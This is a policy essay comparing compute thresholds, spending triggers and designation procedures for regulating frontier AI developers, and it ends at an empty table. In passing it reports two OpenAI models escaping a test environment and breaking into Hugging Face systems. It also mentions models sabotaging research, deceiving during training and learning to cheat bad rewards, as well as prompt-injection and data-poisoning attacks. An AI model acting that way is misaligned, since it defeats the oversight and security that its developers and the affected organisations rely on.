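Experts at the workshops that Toner and Fist summarised had already identified compute's main advantages: it tracks capability, regulators can check it, and it spares small companies. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider it the most suitable measure available, partly because regulators can use it before there is a finished model to test.

A university laboratory with 64 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need about fifty years, running them continuously at full speed, to reach 10^26 operations, and about five years to reach 10^25. It could ignore both thresholds without consulting a lawyer. Under a law that covered every model with "dangerous capabilities", it could not be so sure that it was exempt.

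Heim and Koessler also call compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They want regulators to use it to identify models that need closer scrutiny through notifications and evaluations, then choose safeguards based on the evaluation results. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that a compute threshold should not determine whether a developer may proceed with a risky activity, because a model's capabilities are already an uncertain guide to the harm it may cause and training compute is an even less direct one. This reasoning is consistent with California's law, whose lighter duties mostly concern publishing and reporting, but it would count against using compute alone to decide which models need approval before release.

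### Why the link has loosened

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it does so. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as programming and receives rewards for good results. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and his article compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures:

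| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | about 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts, so only figures from the same company are comparable. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at nearly the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

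These figures suggest that an operation can now yield very different amounts of capability depending on when and how a developer uses it. The timing of recent progress supports this. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best score on the index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. The figures leave out how many operations each model took. They also do not reveal a loophole in the count, because the European and Californian thresholds include reinforcement learning.

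Training compute thresholds also leave out the computation used to run a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions models that reason step by step before answering, and best-of-n sampling, in which a model produces many answers and the user or a program keeps the best. A hacker who asks for two hundred attack programs and automatically tries each one is much more likely to get a working one than a hacker who asks for only one, even though the model has had no further training.

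Distillation reduces total training compute more directly. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which takes much less compute than learning the same abilities from raw text. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pretraining. *Beyond Training* lists two other ways to reach frontier capability below a threshold: reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a trained model into a larger one instead of starting again.

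Most companies have little reason to adopt such methods just to avoid current American laws, since writing a safety report costs far less than redesigning a training run. But developers use them because they save money.

### Three years of cheaper training

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers find ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that it was improving about sixfold a year. If that rate continues, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / 6^*t* operations after *t* years. The table also gives the number of chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, that could finish the work in about twelve days at full speed.

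| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips for a twelve-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 460 |

The model would drop below the European threshold after about fifteen months. After three years, an organisation with a few hundred chips could build it, and that organisation would have the same status as the university laboratory under every compute threshold now in force.

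The last row is probably too low. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a method makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times as efficient. The gains that companies measure at the frontier may therefore be smaller in a run on 460 chips. But the conclusion would hold even if efficiency only tripled each year, because the model would then need 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years, well under the European figure.

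Recent data hint at faster progress in 2026. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A company can lower its loss by using more compute or by using the same amount better, so this trend alone is not enough to calculate a new rate of efficiency improvement. OpenAI's capability scores have not accelerated as much, as Radar Digital notes in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

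Whether all this makes a fixed threshold obsolete depends on what a legislature wants it to do. A threshold meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger has to fall as efficiency rises. A fixed number could work for longer if the aim is to cover the leading developers, provided they keep increasing the compute they use for each model.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan's article of 4 December 2026 casts doubt on that condition. Kaplan stated that most of the year's Claude models stayed under 10^26 and argued that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capability. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could remain at the frontier in future without any training run above 10^26, even if it set no limit on the pace of its research. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic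 data and reinforcement learning. But outsiders can learn much less than they used to from the total for one training run.

The statement covers only "most" models, and Anthropic did not publish a figure for each. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the training that follows pretraining, as the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified. Vladimir Nesov, who has published estimates of training compute, replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well exceed 10^26. He expects the company's next large pretraining run to use about 1.5 × 10^27. These are one outsider's guesses, but they are consistent with the statement.

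If Kaplan is right, California's law still covers Anthropic, since one model above the 10^26 threshold is enough to keep a company covered. But the law's duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to a Claude model below the threshold, even if that model outperformed everything on the market at release. A competitor that never passed the threshold would have no duties under the law. Kaplan's prediction matters more for this second case, because it suggests such a competitor could exist.

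The European threshold is in a better position. Anthropic's statement does not indicate that its leading models fall below 10^25, and the Commission can designate a model that does. But at a sixfold yearly gain, the two thresholds are only fifteen months of progress apart.

The disclosure also weakens a traditional argument for compute, that outsiders can check it. McCandlish said that people often overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. Nesov had put the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26 operations and now thinks that was too high. Regulators with access to a company's records could do better, but they first have to know which companies to ask. Public counts of models above 10^25 or 10^26 operations have the same problem, because developers seldom publish their totals and the people counting have to estimate them. If the estimates can be wrong by a factor of three or four, a model listed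 at 2 × 10^26 could easily be below 10^26.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers, and the figure it disclosed strengthens that request. But the disclosure also gave rivals a useful clue about how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, and the lower threshold would bring more of those models under the law. Self-interest is therefore a weak reason to doubt the figure.

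Four days before Kaplan's article, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a 10^25 threshold as a burden on smaller developers that would help laboratories with more money. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put leading models at around 10^27, a hundred times the proposed line. Many of the Claude models are within a factor of ten of that line. His worry about costs is reasonable, but a law can address it by reserving the expensive duties for companies with high revenue, as California's does.

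### What belongs in the count?

Even a company reporting its compute honestly has to decide what to include. Suppose Norlund, the imaginary developer, uses 3 × 10^25 operations for the training run that produces its new model. Before that, it used 5 × 10^25 to generate exercises and solutions for the new model to learn from, using an older model. It also used 4 × 10^25 on two failed runs that it abandoned. Its total is 3 × 10^25 if it counts only the final run, 8 × 10^25 if it adds the generated data, and 1.2 × 10^26 if it also adds the failed runs. Only the highest figure passes California's threshold.

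There is a good case for counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, since the new model owes some of its ability to that work. A recital of the EU's AI Act does count it, along with fine-tuning. But the same reasoning could also justify counting the compute used to train the model that generated the data. If Norlund trained its model on the outputs of another company's model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, counting those operations would classify every small model trained this way as a frontier model, including many weak ones. Excluding them could leave a strong model below the threshold.

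Counting failed runs toward the total is harder to justify. The finished model contains nothing from a crashed run, and counting it would make a clumsy developer reach the threshold sooner than a skilled one with an equally capable model. But a failed run often teaches the developer how to make the next one succeed, and Kaplan's remark about experiments suggests that a good deal of the compute behind a modern model goes into work of this kind.

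The type of operation matters too. Developers can store numbers with 16 bits or with 8, which is less precise but faster. Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 8-bit operations 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones, compared with about twice as fast on older chips. In the time Rubin chips take to perform 5 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit format, they could perform 2.2 × 10^26 in 8-bit format. California's law counts both kinds equally, so the choice of format could determine whether the law applies.

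Some models no longer have a clear end to their training. For example, a model might use 6 × 10^25 operations before release and another 10^24 each week to learn from new material. It would reach 10^26 after forty weeks, even if nothing important happened in the fortieth. Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic already make some new versions by continuing to pretrain existing models instead of starting afresh. A regulator then has to decide whether each version is a new model, and whether the compute used for its predecessors counts towards its total.

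Thresholds also apply to one model at a time. If three models, each trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, divide up a task so that one plans, one writes code and one checks it, none of them counts as a frontier model in California, however well they work as a group. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were able to do this partly because of the tools and freedom they had during the test, which training compute does not measure.

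*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a record that would avoid several of these disputes. Each company would log all the computing time it uses, including failed runs, synthetic data and weekly updates, along with the purpose, chip type and model involved. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would be under pressure to mislabel research, but they believe stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That is far smaller than the more than fourfold change in the count that the choice of number format can cause. Because the log measures a whole company's computing rather than one model's training, it suits a firm-level rule better than a threshold for models.

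### Would pretraining loss work better?

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories use pretraining loss to set common limits on how far they advance before their ability to monitor AI catches up. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR's staff who considered loss "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. Loss reflects those efficiency gains, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

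Kaplan accepts loss as a research tool but objects to it as a limit. One reason is that reinforcement learning adds capability that loss doesn't measure, so a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Another is that a company can easily make its loss look worse, for instance by changing the last phase of pretraining, without weakening the finished product. Customers pay for what the product can do, so to look weak on a broad capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push laboratories towards more intensive reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat.

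Using loss as a legal threshold also poses a practical problem, because OpenAI measures it on its own private code. A regulator would need a common test text that no developer had seen, and would have to keep it secret. Capability scores avoid most of Kaplan's objections but come late, because a developer gets the final result only when the model is nearly ready. Compute is the only one of the three measures that a company can know before it starts training.

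### Lower, more often, and not alone

These weaknesses matter less if compute serves only as a first filter. The threshold should then be low, because the developer of a harmless model only has to notify the regulator and run some tests before the regulator can let it go, while a dangerous model that the filter misses may not be examined by anyone outside the company. The European law works much like this, since a provider above 10^25 floating-point operations can try to show that its model is an exception. Setting the threshold at the level of the largest training runs loses most of the advantage of using compute as a first filter.

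The usual answer to rising efficiency is to update thresholds periodically, but they would have to fall quickly. To keep covering the same capability, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^25 within a year. A legislature that took fifteen months to act on an expert recommendation would enact a threshold ten times too high. The European Commission has the best chance of keeping up because it can lower its threshold without a new statute, whereas officials under the American state laws cannot.

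According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the updated definitions should cover developers "who are themselves at the frontier" and, in the upper tier, well-resourced ones. California's review therefore does not aim at a fixed level of danger, either. A small company that matched the best 2026 models in 2029 would not be at the frontier. One argument for leaving it out is that the leading laboratories would have had three years to learn what such models do, and others would have had time to prepare defences. That argument is weaker for biological weapons, because the knowledge a model provides does not become less dangerous when better models appear.

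If a regulator kept lowering the threshold as dangerous models took less compute to train, by the third year it would cover organisations with a few hundred chips, including many universities. The threshold would then no longer exempt small developers, and at some point the regulator would have to replace it with tests of what each model can do.

Adding other criteria can correct a compute threshold's errors in both directions. The power to designate models below the threshold lets an authority respond to an unusually efficient developer, and a revenue or spending test can relieve a small developer above it of duties. California's governor has gone further, recommending that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even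 stronger*, 2026). If "all" includes a start-up that adapts someone else's model for dentists, the state will still need some way to decide which companies auditors should focus on. Compute can help with that choice, but a low figure should not be enough to rule a company out.

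## Which developers would a firm-level trigger catch?

A law based on a developer's spending would still cover Anthropic, however few operations its next model took to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for such a firm-level trigger in July 2025, well over a year before Anthropic disclosed how little compute many of its models need. Their main example was o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics even though its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations.

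### The $1 billion trigger

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, a company meets the $1 billion threshold if it spent that much on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. Because planned spending counts, a new laboratory with a budget of $2 billion would come under the law in January, before it has trained anything and a year earlier than under a rule based only on the previous year's spending. A regulator would have to see internal budgets to check planned spending.

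The definition of research limits the trigger to general-purpose AI. It covers work on models that learn from large and varied data, where the stated or foreseeable aim is for the models to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people do, or better. A bank that trains a fraud detector falls outside the definition, however much it spends.

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration. A legislature could choose another sum, combine spending with a compute threshold, or count only what a company spends on computing. Suppose Norlund, the imaginary developer, spends $600 million on computing and $700 million on researchers and data. It would meet a $1 billion threshold for all research spending but not one for computing alone. The narrower threshold is easier to check, because cloud providers issue invoices, but it favours companies that spend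 more on people.

### The comparison with banks

American law regulates many banks and insurers as institutions, with requirements that vary with their size, while drug regulation starts from the product. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to how the risk arises. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and a manufacturer can rarely make a drug more dangerous after shipping it. A bank provides its services continuously, so a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

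They think a widely used AI system resembles the bank. Attackers constantly look for new ways to get past its safeguards, trick it with instructions hidden on web pages, or plant material in its training data that makes it misbehave later. If hundreds of millions of people and many businesses use the same system, one successful attack could cause failures across the economy, even if the model could not help anyone build a weapon. The developer has to watch for such attacks for as long as it offers the system.

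This is a good reason to supervise the company continuously, but the comparison with banks is less useful for deciding which companies to supervise. Supervisors already know who the banks are because banks need a licence, but nobody needs a licence to train a model. Financial supervisors can also measure much of the danger a bank poses in money, such as its debts and likely losses, whereas an AI company's budget is only a rough sign of what its models can do.

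### Risks that belong to no single model

A company can create serious risks that a rule about models would not address. A developer might guard a valuable training method poorly, allowing a foreign government to steal it and build powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage the systems that keep dangerous work safe, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such sabotage. Lawmakers could try to regulate dangerous algorithms directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a legal description of them might reveal secrets.

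Risks can also come from combining models or from how a company uses them. In one example, a developer removes dangerous biological knowledge from its most capable autonomous model but keeps a weaker model that still has it. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the first could get the knowledge from the second. In another, a company uses a model internally to trade on financial markets, and the danger depends on the company's trading strategy, other software and staff as well as on the model. A misaligned model, one that doesn't behave as its developer intended, could do wider damage if the company used it to train other models or to watch for intruders.

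These examples were hypothetical in 2025. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, which gave the argument some support because the escape did not depend on the models alone.

Duties that cover the whole company also avoid disputes about what counts as a new model. Developers often adjust or combine existing models, and requiring a full report after every small change would make little sense. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its systems. Between these reports, it would also report major decisions likely to add substantial capability or risk.

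However, these arguments concern what the duties should cover, and a law can attach such duties to a compute threshold. California's law already does this to some extent, since its safety frameworks must cover internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a combination could be a sensible intermediate step. Their case for a spending trigger therefore rests mainly on the weaknesses of compute as a measure, and Anthropic's disclosure has strengthened that part of the argument.

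### Can a company split up its spending?

A developer could try to avoid the trigger by dividing its research among several companies. If Norlund set up three subsidiaries that each spent $400 million, none would reach $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this. Courts can sometimes hold owners responsible for a company that exists only on paper, and bankruptcy courts can pool the assets of related firms. Labour law can treat nominally separate employers as one, and banking law tests whether companies are under common control. They also expect the frontier to have so few companies that an attempt at evasion would be obvious.

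A statute can settle most of this in advance by adding up the spending of affiliates, as the FRONTIER Act does. A draft statute by Ball counts companies as affiliates if one holds at least 25% of the other's voting interests, can appoint most of its governing body or otherwise has a controlling influence. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, so the two would be affiliates if its votes matched its stake. This would not matter for them, because both are far above any threshold. But with a percentage this low, a start-up could come under the heaviest duties because a large software company had bought 26% of its votes, if the law added the investor's spending to the start-up's own.

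Partnerships are harder to deal with than subsidiaries. Suppose Norlund spends $700 million on research, and an independent cloud company pays another $600 million for the training run in exchange for a share of the revenue. Neither controls the other, and neither reaches $1 billion. Even if the deal were obvious, a regulator could do little unless the law covered joint projects. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention "related entities acting in concert" in their conclusion, and a statute would need similar wording.

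### What counts as AI spending?

Large technology companies do not publish separate accounts for general-purpose AI. Alphabet reported spending $49.3 billion on research and development in 2024, which covered everything from search to self-driving cars, and Meta reported $43.9 billion. The missing breakdown hardly matters for these two, because Alphabet would pass the $1 billion test if just over 2% of its research and development spending went to general-purpose AI, and Meta would pass at 2.3%.

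The problem is more serious for companies near the line. Suppose Norlund buys chips for $3 billion, spreads the cost over five years in its accounts and pays its researchers $300 million a year. Its annual expenses are $900 million, although it paid out $3.3 billion in the first year. The July 2026 U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act counts what a developer paid or incurred, however it books the cost, so the full $3.3 billion could count in the first year. Ball's draft refers to expenditure that American accounting rules recognise and that is "predominantly attributable" to frontier research, which Norlund could argue means $900 million.

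Norlund would also have to divide the cost of its chips between research and serving customers. The FRONTIER Act's definition lists development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, but not running a finished product. If customers used 80% of the chips' time, only $600 million of the purchase would count. A log of computing time, which Dean and Larsen proposed for another purpose, would show this split better than financial accounts.

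The FRONTIER Act also counts spending on any kind of artificial intelligence. A carmaker could spend $1 billion on self-driving software over three years and meet the spending part of the test for a large developer. It would still have no duties under the Act, because those apply only to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The broad definition works only because of this training condition. If spending were the only test, a regulator would need the narrower definition and would have to decide which projects met it.

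### Smaller developers

The most serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, then in three years about 460 chips could train a model that now needs 100,000. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $14 million. Even if staff and experiments cost ten times as much as the chips, the developer would spend only about $150 million in total.

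Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a firm-level law might be inadequate in such a world, but argue that it would still be necessary. Some risks, such as skilled deception during training, would remain particular to the most advanced models, and regulators would still need to understand what those models can do. A second law of the same kind might cover developers behind the frontier if there were few enough of them. If there were many, governments might have to restrict who can use or possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models, but they say they have no very good answer to the larger problem.

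The part of their reply about evidence is convincing. If regulators learn in 2026 what the leading models can do, they have some warning about what much smaller developers will be able to build by 2029. But a warning does not prevent a small company from releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons, so a law based on spending also needs a trigger for such abilities.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act bill defines a frontier model by what it can do and also covers systems that combine several models, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Providers would have to give the federal government access for testing, but they would not need approval before release or have to fix problems the tests found. The bill could therefore reach a small company with a dangerous model. Developers would still have some reason not to look for dangerous abilities,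 but a weaker one if the only consequence is a government test.

### Open weights and foreign developers

The comparison with banks fits open-weight models badly. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot monitor use, correct the model or withdraw it. The model is then more like a drug that has left the factory, except that other people can also make it more dangerous by removing its safeguards. Supervising the developer can still do some good before release. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the developer would have to publish a report before or when it deploys a substantially modified model.

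A start-up that downloads a published model and retrains it for a few million dollars would stay far below any spending threshold. A firm-level law can at most make the original developer consider this possibility before publishing the model.

The FRONTIER Act covers companies operating in interstate or foreign commerce, so a Chinese company that offers a frontier model to Americans could fall under it. American officials would find it very hard to check that company's spending, but they could more easily examine the model itself, especially if its weights are public. For foreign companies, a trigger based on tests of the model is therefore more practical than one based on accounts. This is an advantage of the EU's power to designate individual models.

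### Seven developers

Most frontier developers are so far above the financial thresholds that older figures are enough to classify them. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, and Meta had about $200 billion. According to press reports of its accounts, OpenAI had revenue of about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and spent $6.7 billion on research and development. Anthropic had revenue of several billion dollars in 2025 and spent more than it took in.

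xAI's chatbot business earned little in comparison, but press reports put the company's cash use in the first nine months of 2025 at $7.8 billion. It belongs to a group with other sources of income, since it merged with the social network X in 2025 and became part of SpaceX in February 2026.

The French developer Mistral had annualized revenue of about $400 million at the start of 2026, so its 2025 revenue must have been lower. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. Spending $1 billion a year on research alone would have used up that money in about two years, so Mistral may or may not have passed the spending test.

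The figures for compute are less reliable, because many are outside estimates. Meta itself reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1, its largest model of 2024. Epoch AI has estimated about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 and about 2 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2. If these estimates were four times too high, Grok 4 would still exceed 10^26, but Mistral Large 2 would be below the European threshold.

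DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model, released in December 2024, for a rough calculation. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token, which is a short piece of text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. About 180 such runs would cost $1 billion, but the company's total spending could be many times the cost of one run. Newer DeepSeek models may also have needed much more compute.

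The table applies the four tests to these developers. California's column uses the upper tier, which requires both 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue. The last column uses the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Developer | EU presumption (10^25) | California's upper tier | $1 billion a year on AI research | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Very likely | Yes | Very large, if a model passed 10^26 (very likely) |
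| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, if at least one model passed 10^26 | Yes | Very large, on the same condition |
| Google | Yes | Very likely | Yes | Very large, if a model passed 10^26 (very likely) |
| Meta | Yes | Revenue yes, compute unknown | Yes | Very large if a model passed 10^26, otherwise no duties |
| xAI | Yes, by estimate | Yes, with affiliates' revenue | Yes | Very large if SpaceX's revenue counts, otherwise probably large |
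| Mistral | Probably | No in 2026 | Unknown | Probably no duties |
| DeepSeek | V3 no, newer models unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None for V3, newer models unknown |

*Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the top tier would contain roughly five companies, and the first five in the table are the obvious candidates. Microsoft and Amazon also have enough money, but they would qualify only if they had trained their own model above 10^26 operations. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" and not on start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

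### Where the triggers disagree

The tests largely catch the same leading developers, so a spending trigger would add few companies today. The results differ for a company that has plenty of money but uses little compute for each model, or one that has little money but uses a lot of compute for each model.

The FRONTIER Act is only partly a firm-level law because of its compute condition. Meta could spend $10 billion on AI in three years and have no duties under the bill if it trained each of its models with 9 × 10^25 operations. The $1 billion test and the European presumption would both cover Meta. If Jared Kaplan is right that a company can stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations, the compute condition could exempt the kind of developer that the bill's higher tiers are for.

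xAI's position depends on the definition of an affiliate. Its own revenue might not reach the $5 billion over three years that the top tier requires, while SpaceX's would. But if xAI is a separate company that SpaceX owns directly, it could use the apparent drafting error in the July text to argue that its parent's revenue does not count. The difference between the tiers is considerable, because only very large developers need a licensed outside assessor. According to Rep. Trahan's office, an assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that no one has this duty for companies in the lower tiers, so the warning system covers only about five developers although the Secretary can issue orders against all of them.

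Mistral is probably subject to the EU's strictest rules for models but outside California's upper tier, because California sets a compute threshold ten times higher and adds a revenue condition. Mistral may soon meet the revenue condition, since it has forecast more than €1 billion for 2026 and California looks at the previous calendar year. From January 2027, the compute condition might be the only one keeping it out of the upper tier.

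DeepSeek is the hardest case for every numerical test. The Center for American Progress counts it among the companies building frontier models, but its V3 model falls below both compute thresholds, and the company's spending is hard to verify from abroad. The European Commission could designate a DeepSeek model anyway, but no official could do so under California's law or the $1 billion test.

Some well-funded laboratories have no customers. The best known is Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as worth $32 billion. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act included a revenue threshold in its definition of a frontier developer, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. A laboratory with no revenue could therefore have trained frontier models without any duties under that draft. The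 July bill removed revenue from the basic definition, but it still counts a developer as large only if it has earned more than $50 million in three years.

The gap is therefore only partly closed. A laboratory that spent $5 billion without selling anything would not need a safety framework, an audit or a registration. It would have to publish a report when it deployed a model, but it might not deploy one for years, and until then its main duty would be to report safety incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace* proposes extending the register to all frontier developers. A spending trigger without a revenue condition would go further by putting the laboratory under the full set of duties.

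All of these thresholds will need revision. A spending threshold has to rise over time if the law is to keep covering only the leading group. For example, a company that spends $300 million on AI this year and increases its budget by half each year will pass $1 billion in three years, even if the leaders grow as fast and it gets no closer to the frontier. A compute threshold has to fall if the law is to keep covering equally capable models. The FRONTIER Act allows officials only to raise thresholds, which suits the spending figures but not the compute figure. *Congress moves at tech pace* proposes letting officials lower the compute threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends a broader power to replace a measure altogether when it no longer serves its purpose.

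## How would a safety designation modelled on the German rule work?

A legislature could borrow the structure of Section 19a, because no single number identifies every dangerous developer. An authority would weigh several factors, name a company, and issue specific orders against it where necessary. The legislature could not keep the German factors or list of practices, because they concern market power. The procedure would also have to be much faster, since developers can release several new models in a year.

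### Criteria tied to severe harm

Section 19a covers only companies with a significant platform business. A safety law could instead cover any company that trains general-purpose AI models or substantially retrains someone else's. It would then apply to a laboratory without customers, but not to a start-up that builds an app on a rented model.

The authority would then consider whether the company's models, resources and position could enable severe harm through misuse, theft or loss of control. As in Germany, an abstract risk would be enough at this stage, and no factor would be essential or have a fixed weight.

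Capability shown in tests would replace market dominance. The authority would examine how well the company's best model, released or not, performs at hacking, biological work and long unsupervised tasks. Similarly, under a US executive order of 2 June 2026, national security agencies must build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training for the test, but a company cannot predict its result and a court would struggle to check it, so it would be a poor sole criterion.

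The designation would consider research spending, as the firm-level trigger does, because it indicates what a company is attempting even if each of its models needs little compute.

The authority should also count the chips a company can use for its own research, whether it owns or rents them. A company with 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second could carry out about 3 × 10^27 operations a year at full speed. That is enough for about 30 training runs of 10^26 operations each, or for many smaller runs that no threshold for individual models would catch. Records of chip purchases and data-centre leases could help the authority check the count. Cloud providers would need an exception for the chips they rent to others.

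Internal use of AI in research has no close equivalent in the German rule, although it resembles the ability to expand into new markets. Suppose Norlund lets its models design and run experiments overnight, and its staff read only a summary in the morning. Norlund might progress faster than outsiders expect, and fewer people would notice if a model sabotaged the work. ARI would have developers file confidential reports on such automation every quarter, and report any major change within four business days. But there is no agreed way to measure how far AI is speeding up its own development, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. Until there is one, this factor can only strengthen a case for designation that rests on other factors.

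Reach would cover how many users a company's models have and whether hospitals, banks or power companies depend on them. It corresponds to the German factor on how much other businesses depend on the company. Reach should not be a requirement for designation, because thieves can steal a model that has never had a customer.

The German law would need two changes. The Bundeskartellamt "may" designate a company that meets the test, but a safety authority should have to, or it could spare a politically connected company. The statute should also say that the authority need not estimate how likely a catastrophe is before it designates a company. Otherwise the company could argue, as MetLife did, that the authority had skipped a required step.

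### Companies that avoid looking for dangers

If capability were the only factor, Norlund could escape designation by never testing whether its model helps with biological weapons. The spending and compute factors reduce the advantage of not testing, because they apply regardless of what the company knows about its models.

A rule about missing tests would reduce it further. If a company has no credible results for a risk area, the authority could assume that its model is as dangerous there as the most dangerous model of similar general ability. Suppose three models score about as high as Norlund's on broad benchmarks, and one of them gives substantial help with a pathogen. If Norlund had no results of its own for that risk, the authority would assume that its model did too. Norlund would then have a reason to run the test if it expected a better result. Germany's burden of proof on justifications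 works similarly.

The authority would still have to find out which tests a company had skipped, so ARI wants government staff to examine developers' practices as well as their models. Testing a model can reveal that it passed a danger level without any response from the company, but staff can find out that the company never ran the test by examining its practices.

Companies would still be somewhat reluctant to test, since a bad result could lead to an order that delays a release. They might also test in ways that make their models look less capable than they are. The presumption helps when a company refuses to test, but only officials who can rerun the tests can detect weak testing.

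### A presumption and an open test

Germany's open criteria are slow to apply, and using them alone would waste a year on companies whose importance is obvious. The European Commission's numerical presumption takes only 45 working days, but numerical thresholds alone would miss a capable developer with low costs.

A safety law should combine a spending threshold with open criteria. It could presume that a company meets the test for designation if it spends, or plans to spend, $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in a calendar year. The company could rebut the presumption with evidence that its models are much weaker than one would expect from its budget. Below that figure, the authority could still designate a developer after an investigation under the open criteria.

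The table follows Norlund through the faster route, assuming that such a law is in force in 2028.

| Date | Step | Effect on Norlund |
|---|---|---|
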